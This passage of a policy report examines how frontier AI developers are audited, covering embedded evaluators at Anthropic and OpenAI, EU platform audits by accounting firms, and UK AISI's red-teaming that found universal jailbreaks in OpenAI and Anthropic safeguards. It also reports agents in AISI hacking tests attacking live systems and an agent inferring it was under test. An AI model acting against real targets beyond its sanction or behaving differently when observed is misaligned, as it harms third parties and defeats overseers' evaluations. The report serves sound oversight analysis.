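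The record of resident inspection is mixed. Inspectors were stationed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio while leaking acid ate a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, which workers discovered in 2002. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. New York Fed staff told him that examiners had become deferential to the banks, and one described seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

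Neither case tests rotation on its own, and Davis-Besse may be better evidence of missed warning signs than of the effects of friendship. But if capture can begin in three weeks, a seven-year limit comes far too late to prevent it. Rotation can still bring in a newcomer who asks why everyone has stopped worrying about something.

Rotating evaluators would be awkward to copy in AI. Gyges puts METR's whole staff at about 35, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. An evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would bring knowledge of a competitor's secrets. A more practical safeguard would be for colleagues who never work at the company to review the embedded team's findings before publication, though they would need to see the same confidential evidence.

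### Who decides what to redact

Chiodo thinks a proposal that reserves the right to withhold material has already failed on safety. That seems too strong, because an evaluator with full access will see things nobody should publish, such as how to defeat a safeguard against biological weapons. Edwards made a better objection when she told Krywko that "redactions are going to be a political and commercial question, not a technical one." Nearly everything a frontier developer knows is "proprietary", and under Anthropic's terms the company itself applies that label to its information.

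METR's November assessment gives her some support, since Anthropic justified its heavy redactions by the risk of speeding up other developers. A company that wants the whole industry to slow down has a safety reason to withhold such information, but it also has a commercial reason if it is ahead of its rivals. Readers can't tell which reason mattered more in a particular case, and the people making the decision may not know either. METR adds that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

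The rule against suppressing unfavourable findings has held up better. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it wrote in its companion review that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. The redactions make it impossible to find out whether an outside expert would have read it differently.

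### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of what those employees risk.

On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) collects the company's first statements. OpenAI said its investigation found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say what the information was or who received it.

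The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter said he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI answered on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

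Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence which account is right. Both could be partly true if the three broke a rule about handling information while doing work that OpenAI had asked them to do. So the case doesn't establish that OpenAI punished anyone for helping an evaluator, or that METR received anything it shouldn't have. It also happened before OpenAI had announced any embedded evaluators.

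The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who was right. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and has heard that one was dismissed for contact with METR, will probably hesitate to volunteer something awkward to an evaluator at the next desk. The evaluator might never know that the engineer held something back. A company could reduce this problem by writing down in advance what staff may tell evaluators and protecting anyone who keeps to those rules.

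### OpenAI's version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had matched Amodei's pledge on the day of the essay. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but gave them much less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

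Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will assess, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for secretly working against their developers and whether anyone would detect this. Under redaction rules similar to Anthropic's, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding it merely dislikes. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

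The rule about staff is stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule has some merit, because office gossip is often wrong and a formal attestation commits the company to a statement. But if Chiodo is right that people are an auditor's most important source, the rule gives OpenAI a say over the most valuable evidence Apollo will collect. After the October dismissals, employees may also wonder how easily OpenAI could identify the source of a statement it is asked to confirm.

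METR's agreement covers OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run, so it has more freedom than it did during its six days at OpenAI over the summer, when the two sides agreed on the questions in advance. METR also plans to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but it isn't an audit, and a definition of "embedded" that counted Goodfire as an independent check would also count any consultant who works on site.

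### From a promise to a requirement

Everything Anthropic and OpenAI have offered so far is voluntary. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the AI industry should police itself at all. He also observes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while winning the race it wants to slow. A listed company would lose more from a bad report, so it would have more reason to regret admitting the evaluators.

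Amodei now also wants legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists embedded evaluators as one of five elements of a possible law on frontier AI, with testing and auditing as a separate element. A group of experts in California was due to advise that month on whether the state should require embedded evaluators.

More than 200 people signed a letter on embedded evaluation from the AI Evaluator Forum, which also publishes standards for outside evaluators. The Forum cannot make developers follow its standards, but a legislature could write similar ones into law, so that each company no longer negotiated its own terms on access and redaction. A law could also stop companies from expelling evaluators whose findings they disliked, which would answer one of Gyges's complaints. Socialising between evaluators and company staff would be harder to regulate.

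## The Big Four's audits of online platforms and their AI assurance services

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires annual outside audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The big accounting firms have done most of these audits, which are the nearest precedent for a compulsory audit of a frontier developer. The auditors have to deal with algorithms that change constantly and judge how well a company manages risks to society, such as harm to children or to elections. Google and Meta, two of the companies they audit, also build frontier models.

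### What the law asks of an auditor

Article 37 of the Act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires each company to pay for its own audit and give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out the detailed rules, also requires access to staff and testing environments. METR, by contrast, can get access to a developer only if the developer consents.

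The auditor must be independent. It cannot have sold the audited company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. It cannot do these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It also needs proven expertise in risk management and the technical skill to do the audit. The company itself checks whether the firm it wants to hire meets these conditions.

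Several organisations can share an audit. The European Commission explains that each must be independent but that they need the expertise only as a group, so an accounting firm could bring in specialists in algorithms. Brundage and colleagues suggest much the same arrangement for frontier AI.

The auditor must reach one of three conclusions on each obligation in the Act: positive, positive with comments, or negative. It must do so with "reasonable assurance", which the Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence. A company that receives anything less than a positive opinion has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

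Under the rules, an auditor assessing risk management must analyse whether the company identified its risks diligently and whether its countermeasures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing how the company dealt with each risk before and after introducing them. Homewood and colleagues would call that a review of adequacy as well as compliance. But the auditor has to test the algorithms only if it reasonably doubts what the company has told it or otherwise decides that tests are necessary.

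### How EY audited YouTube

EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) covers nine months ending in May 2024. Google's managers first signed a statement that YouTube had complied with the Act, apart from some obligations they listed, and EY then examined that statement. EY worked under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical accounts, and the American equivalent. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques that ISAE 3000 inherits from financial auditing: inspecting records or code, watching a procedure, questioning people, getting confirmation from third parties, and independently repeating a procedure.

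EY needed a definite pass-or-fail criterion for each obligation. Where the law was vague, Google supplied a definition and EY decided whether it was reasonable. For example, the Act requires that users be able to communicate "rapidly" with a platform's point of contact. Google took this to mean that the process must not hinder anyone from submitting a message, so reply time did not count. EY visited the site from a European internet address, tried each way of asking for help, and concluded that YouTube complied.

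EY also had to decide how much error to tolerate. For the obligations about points of contact, it required any relevant control (an internal check or procedure) to have worked for at least 95% of the period. It would treat an error rate above 5% as a breach, along with any smaller error that was serious for another reason.

EY took samples because nobody can check every decision a platform makes. It usually examined 25 cases from a large group if it had several controls to rely on. If it had only one control, or was testing results directly, it either examined more cases, typically 60, or looked for other evidence. If it found one random error in a sample of 25, it tested at least 15 more cases. If it judged an error to be systematic, it immediately counted it as non-compliance.

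These numbers suit routine mistakes. If 5% of a platform's notices to users were defective, a random sample of 25 would contain no defective ones about 28% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5% of the time. But if a safeguard failed once in a thousand uses, a sample of 60 uses would contain no failures 94% of the time. A failure rate that hardly matters for notices about deleted comments could matter enormously for a filter meant to stop people getting help with a biological weapon. An accounting firm could keep its method and set stricter thresholds, but it would need somebody who understands the danger to choose them.

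EY's overall opinion was "qualified (negative)", meaning that YouTube had complied except for the problems EY listed. EY declined to judge two things that would be central to an audit of a frontier AI developer.

EY gave no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", noting that algorithms may not work consistently and can repeat their programmers' biases. However, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY read code and documentation for YouTube's recommendation system and checked that the main factors matched the ones YouTube had described in public. This check establishes that the description is accurate, but not how the system affects its users.

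EY also gave no opinion on Google's interpretation of the law. EY could reject one of Google's definitions as insufficient, but it says professional standards forbid auditors from writing their own criteria. This would seriously limit audits of AI developers, because each developer writes its whole safety framework. An auditor using EY's method could confirm that a developer had run every test it promised without assessing whether those tests could detect the danger.

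### Which firm audited whom, and what they found

Three of the Big Four did 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. PwC did none.

| Auditor in the first round | Services audited |
|---|---|
| EY | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Google Search, Pinterest and Snapchat, among others |
| KPMG | TikTok and AliExpress, among others |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn and Booking.com, among others |
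| FTI Consulting | X |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia |

Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations against which auditors assessed these services. A negative conclusion on any one of them makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 84% of overall opinions were negative in the first round and 83% in the second, while Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative opinions out of 19 in the first. With so many negative results, the overall opinion gives readers little help in telling careful companies from careless ones.

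The conclusions on individual obligations are more useful. KPMG found that 11% of them were negative in the first round and 6% in the second, while positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%. The hardest obligation was to tell people promptly what a platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of services failed it. Accountants are good at finding this sort of failure because they can check whether a notice went out on time.

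Some of the improvement may come from how KPMG counted, because its percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The Commission was investigating many of those, and one would expect to find breaches among them. Stripchat, a pornography site, had only positive conclusions and Wikipedia had the highest share of negative ones, but their auditors graded whole articles of the law. KPMG copied each grade to every obligation under the article, so one finding could count several times. KPMG's comparison also included its own audits.

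The audits revealed information that the platforms had not disclosed. For example, Holznagel learned from EY's work that Facebook counts users as "frequently" posting illegal content once they reach seven infringements in a year, and that it then blocks them for 24 hours. He considers this surprisingly lenient. Publishing such definitions lets outsiders challenge them, even when the auditor has accepted them. A developer's private definition of "substantial" help with a weapon would be worth publishing for the same reason.

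### Where the auditors stopped

In the first round of DSA audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations and KPMG skipped six of TikTok's, while the Commission was investigating both platforms. EY argued that it could not form an opinion because the investigators might have contrary evidence it had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces the practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. He suspects the firms are really worried about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

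Holznagel finds no legal basis for withholding these conclusions. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so a lack of access doesn't explain it. The firms' argument has some merit, because an investigator with legal powers may well know more than an auditor. But an auditor can still say what its own evidence supports and add that other evidence may exist. By the end of 2025 the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold conclusions in this way.

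The same reluctance would do more damage in AI. A serious incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, is likely to lead to an official investigation, which is when the public would most want to hear from the auditor.

The reluctance to interpret the law also had practical effects. Large platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram offered one but did not remember the user's choice. Holznagel points out that EY never mentioned the problem, and thinks this is because EY had not worked out what the law required. In his view, the Act itself is the criterion, and anyone assessing compliance has to decide what it means.

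Solarova and colleagues compared the technical depth of EY's audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with that of KPMG's audit of TikTok. The Act bans advertising based on profiling to anyone a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's way of telling minors from adults, but published neither a method nor an accuracy figure. For Meta, EY accepted the age a user had given as enough for reasonable certainty, though children often lie about their age.

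KPMG was more candid in its audit of TikTok, writing that it could not obtain enough evidence to judge whether users' choices had properly altered their recommendations throughout the period, because the system kept changing. KPMG reached negative conclusions where it admitted such limits, while EY reached positive conclusions about YouTube on claims for which it published no supporting statistics. If this pattern holds more widely, auditors who are honest about uncertainty give their clients worse results than auditors who are not.

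Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of four audits and examined only a few provisions, so the missing methods may be described in confidential annexes. Zornetta (2026), who studied all 19 first-round audits, also found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' disclosures.

As a remedy, Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users, let the algorithm respond to them, and analyse the results. METR and Apollo Research test AI models in a similar way. Auditors could also repeat these tests during the year, instead of relying on a check that a control worked on one particular day.

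### How X replaced a critical auditor

X hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four, for its first audit. FTI ignored the industry's guidance and reached conclusions on obligations that the Commission was investigating. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on how a platform managed systemic risk. For example, X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but could not produce it.

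X did not follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, replying that the rules were uncertain and that the Commission might reach different conclusions. It then replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group, and BDO (2025) did the second audit under ISAE 3000. BDO withheld judgement wherever the Commission was investigating. Every conclusion it reached was positive or positive with comments, but according to KPMG, BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. When EY faced the same problem at Facebook and Instagram, it gave no overall opinion.

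Changing auditors is legal, and X may have had other reasons for doing so. Of the 19 services with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X's case still exposes a weakness in the independence rules. They bar an auditor from earning a bonus for a good result, but a company can replace its auditor after a bad one.

FTI was less cautious than the other auditors under the same law, which is also evidence that the law did not force them to be so cautious. It has been just as firm with another client, Pornhub. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year running. Pornhub argues that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument, and Pornhub has again refused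 to introduce the checks.

### What the firms sell as AI assurance

The Big Four also want to audit AI systems directly. In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell AI assurance services, and that they hoped to assess products such as self-driving cars and programs that detect cancer (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*). PwC's British firm said it would launch its service "soon", and it was already checking whether clients' chatbots gave accurate answers or showed bias.

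EY's Pragasen Morgan was more cautious. He told Kissin that neither EY nor any other Big Four firm was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, because models change over time and don't always respond to a situation in the same way. He also said a firm could face large liabilities if a product it had vouched for went wrong. The threat of a lawsuit gives an accounting firm a strong reason to be careful before it signs anything, but also a reason to define an audit so narrowly that its conclusion carries little legal risk, as EY did when it excluded YouTube's algorithms.

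The services were still developing more than a year later. In August 2026, Alkan wrote in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA that firms were selling diagnostics and reviews of how clients govern AI, with formal attestation and certification to follow "in time". He says the Big Four now use AI to audit companies' accounts on a huge scale, but are much less prepared to audit the AI that their clients use.

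ISAE 3000 can be used for AI assurance because it applies to almost any subject. It governs how an auditor gathers evidence and reports a conclusion, but does not define a safe AI system. Germany has a more specific standard, IDW PS 861, which the German institute of auditors wrote for AI systems. An auditor using it can give an opinion on whether a company's controls are well designed or, after more testing, on whether they also worked over a period. Alkan reports that about 60% of German audit firms now have a centre of expertise in AI.

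None of the Big Four has published an opinion on a frontier developer's safety framework. A firm may have reviewed one privately, but outsiders could not assess that work. When Anthropic wanted a large professional firm as an embedded evaluator, it chose Accenture, a consultancy outside the Big Four. EY has come closest through its work for Google and Meta, but that work concerned YouTube and Facebook, not how either company's AI models could be misused.

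Platform audits and AI assurance will soon overlap. On August 31, 2026, the Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act, raising the number of services covered by that part to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The duties begin in January 2027, and the Commission's rules allow up to a year from then for the first audit.

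That audit will cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI may also have to assess the risks of the underlying chat system, including its effects on public security and mental health. Even on this broad reading, the Act concerns a service offered to the public, so an auditor would have no obvious reason to examine a more capable model that OpenAI used only internally, the kind METR worries about most.

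### Staff, scale and clearance

The Big Four have the scale for ordinary audits. EY uses its main platform for about 160,000 audits a year. It could send people to every frontier developer in the same month, and it already has procedures for sampling records, reviewing junior staff's work and deciding who signs. METR, by contrast, has to hire or borrow people for a large project.

The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* reports a *Financial Times* analysis of more than 50,000 job advertisements. Roles requiring AI skills made up almost 7% of the four firms' postings in 2025, up from less than 2% in 2022, while audit jobs made up just under 3%. But the firms wanted many of the AI specialists to build tools or advise clients on using AI, and the jobs that required experience of both auditing and AI were mostly for developing software to help auditors.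 PwC's global chair, Mohamed Kande, said the firm was looking for "hundreds and hundreds" of AI engineers and could not find them.

The Big Four have the technical competence to check whether a developer followed its written procedures, but little else without outside specialists. An engineer who can build a chatbot for a tax department can't necessarily tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. The platform audits make this limit fairly clear, since the auditors had a legal right to the data and still avoided judging the algorithms.

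Security clearance is less of an obstacle for the Big Four than for a small nonprofit, because they do a lot of government work and already employ people with clearances. KPMG, for example, has audited the US Army's accounts. But the cleared staff are mostly accountants and consultants, so a firm would still have to find cleared biologists or weapons experts before it could check the most sensitive evaluations.

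### Selling AI and auditing its makers

Their size helps the Big Four stay independent. Each earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so the fee for one safety audit would be a tiny share of its revenue. A developer could not put the firm out of business by hiring another auditor.

However, the firms also have other dealings with developers. In May 2024, PwC became the first reseller and the largest customer of OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT. In October 2025, Deloitte announced that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 staff and train 15,000 of them to help clients use it. A bad safety report on OpenAI would therefore hurt a product that PwC sells, and if Deloitte criticised Anthropic, it might have to explain to clients why it had recommended Claude.

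EY audits the accounts of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta, and Deloitte audits Microsoft's. American securities rules bar an auditor from holding shares in a company whose accounts it audits, going into business with it, designing its financial systems or making decisions for its managers. The auditor can still buy the company's products as an ordinary customer, but PwC would have to stop reselling ChatGPT if it became the auditor of OpenAI's accounts and these rules applied.

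Those restrictions protect the audit of the accounts, so a firm that audited only a developer's safety practices would fall under looser rules. EY writes that the American accountants' code required it to be independent of Google for the YouTube audit, and the Digital Services Act bans conflicts of interest in general terms. But the Act's specific test covers services the auditor sells to the company. It doesn't clearly cover money the auditor earns by selling the company's products to others, which is the more obvious problem with AI. The Act also allows one firm to audit both a company's accounts and its platforms, as EY does for Google. Google reappointed EY for the second round of platform audits.

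Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* noted that many of the auditors in the first round already had relationships with the platforms. For frontier AI, a legislature could extend the 12-month rule to reselling and joint marketing. Few large firms might then be eligible to audit a popular developer, since a firm that advises thousands of businesses on AI will want to offer them the best-known models.

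### What inspectors find in the firms' audits

Unlike AI evaluators, accounting firms have an outside inspector who reviews their completed audits. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board selects audits of listed companies and checks whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. In its 2024 inspections, the board found that the Big Four's American firms lacked enough evidence in 20% of the audits it examined, down from 26% the year before.

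One in five is a high failure rate for the work these firms know best, where the standards are decades old and a mistake can lead to a lawsuit. It doesn't mean that a fifth of all their audits are defective, because the Board deliberately chooses many of the riskier ones, and a firm can reach the right opinion with too little evidence. Still, the figure is a reason to doubt that a well-known firm's name guarantees careful work, particularly on a subject as unsettled as AI safety.

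Regulators also punish misconduct. In 2024 the Board fined KPMG's Dutch audit firm $25 million after staff widely shared answers to training tests. Albert notes that in 2025 the British regulator fined BDO, the firm that replaced FTI at X, £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years. These cases embarrass the profession, but they came to light because regulators had the power to investigate. If METR or Apollo Research cut corners, readers would have to hope that a colleague or a developer pointed it out.

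This supervision would not automatically cover a Big Four firm's opinion on a frontier developer's safety framework. The Board inspects audits of listed companies' accounts and of certain financial brokers, which would not include such an opinion. Unless a legislature gave the job to the Board or another inspector, the firm itself and its fellow accountants would check the work.

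## Britain's AI Security Institute as an outside assessor

AISI is good at testing the most capable models but has no legal right to access them, which is the reverse of the accounting firms' position.

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. By AISI's account, the leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, agreed at the summit to collaborate on safety evaluations. Within a year AISI had tested several models before their release.

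### Access by invitation

AISI still relies on that kind of agreement. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but the government has not yet given AISI that power.

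AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, asks companies for a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular talks with their own testers. The quickest automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and the most in-depth tests take several weeks. To save time, AISI writes and reviews its methods and a draft report before it receives the model. This also makes it harder for anyone to change the methods later in response to awkward results.

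In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had done so. Only American organisations could use the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, so the decision not to submit it may not have been entirely Anthropic's.

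Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. An American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The companies had already launched three models on September 22. AISI could still test the public versions as any customer could, but only with the safeguards switched on.

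AISI regained access after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. But when reporters pressed him on whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

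Under voluntary access, a company that wants its safeguards tested may offer engineers, prototypes and weekly meetings, while a company compelled to grant access may provide only the legal minimum. AISI also had a minister to lobby for it, which METR would not have had. But neither advantage helps with a company that has something to hide. Britain also had no law protecting AISI's access, and an American request was enough to interrupt it.

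### Attacking the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2025, AISI began its most thorough work on safeguards, trying to get past OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests.

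OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving AISI unusually deep access. AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, models with some of their guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so testers could keep working after an ordinary attacker would have been banned.

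Each time AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and AISI attacked it again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. It also closed gaps that had let harmful material pass without moderation.

AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. However, OpenAI doesn't give success rates from before and after, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. The tests also used OpenAI's own definition of biological misuse, so they would not have covered dangers outside that definition. EY's audit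 of YouTube had a similar limitation because EY accepted Google's definitions.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, did similar work on Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received descriptions of the safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores as they worked. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw. Anthropic doesn't say which of the two found it.

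These tests repeatedly attacked a protection and checked whether the repair held, which the platform audits rarely did. But the detailed public accounts come from the two companies. AISI's own post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' websites.

### GPT-5.5 and the fix nobody could check

In April 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the safeguards meant to contain it. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Claude Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated multi-stage attack on a company's network, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that nobody was defending the network. It failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had yet done.

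The safeguards did worse. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem stopped AISI from verifying the final version.

OpenAI released the model on April 23, a week before AISI published these findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards as the company's strongest to date. That may well be right, and the last changes may have worked, but the public got the model before AISI could confirm that they did. An auditor whose approval the company needed could have asked for a working version and waited for it before approving the release.

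### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

AISI used to publish very little about individual models. In May 2024 it declined to say which models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counts only two detailed evaluations that AISI had published by early 2026. AISI has since become more open, publishing reports on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

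AISI publishes other results only in pooled form, without naming the models. Its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they have tested, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. These results can help a minister decide whether safeguards are improving, but a hospital choosing between two chatbots needs to know which result belongs to which model.

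Developers publish some of AISI's findings themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment, its safeguards, and how easily others can monitor it. AISI also shares findings privately with companies, national security partners and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

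Some of this secrecy is justified, because published jailbreaks would help attackers and a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them. Members of the international network AISI belongs to agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* acknowledges that they have not settled what evaluators should withhold. AISI could at least publish, for every model it tests, what access it had and whether it finished testing. Neither fact would help an attacker, and whether it finished was among the most informative things AISI reported about GPT-5.5.

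### Why this is not yet auditing

AISI has consistently stated the limits of its role. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes AISI's work as a "secondary check". AISI is not a regulator, does not designate any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Later that year, AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out plans to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but repeats that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

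AISI has not published a judgement on whether any developer complied with its own safety framework. It has the background to attempt one, since it has held a conference on such frameworks and published research on safety cases. It may have given companies its opinion in private, but that would not give outsiders assurance.

AISI's safeguard tests resemble an audit in that they use non-public information to check the important claim that a protection works, but they lack a set of criteria and a conclusion. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk from a highly capable model, so a compliance reviewer would ask what evidence OpenAI had on April 23 that GPT-5.5's final safeguards met that requirement. AISI's six-hour jailbreak and the unverified repair would be central to the answer, but AISI reported them without addressing that question.

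Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British assurance industry, partly by setting requirements that private firms would have to meet. They concede that this goes beyond AISI's current remit as a security research body and would need a political decision. Under their plan, AISI would help define a competent audit, and other organisations would carry out the audits.

### Skill, secrets and capacity

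AISI clearly has the technical skill to evaluate models and attack safeguards. It found weaknesses that two of the best-resourced safety teams in the industry had missed. It also wrote Inspect, the open-source testing software that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. There is less evidence that it could check a company's internal decisions, which would require interviewing staff and tracing who approved a release.

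AISI has had one serious safety incident of its own. In August 2026, it disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it against live systems.

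AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, to improve its security. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs them. Several developers had similar accidents, and AISI was open about its own. But AISI investigated itself with help from another part of the same government, and an organisation that assesses other people's containment should expect outsiders to ask who checks its own.

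In April 2026, AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed part of the research history. AISI's own experiment thus showed that a model may be able to tell that AISI is testing it. This bears on Transluce's later finding that models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be.

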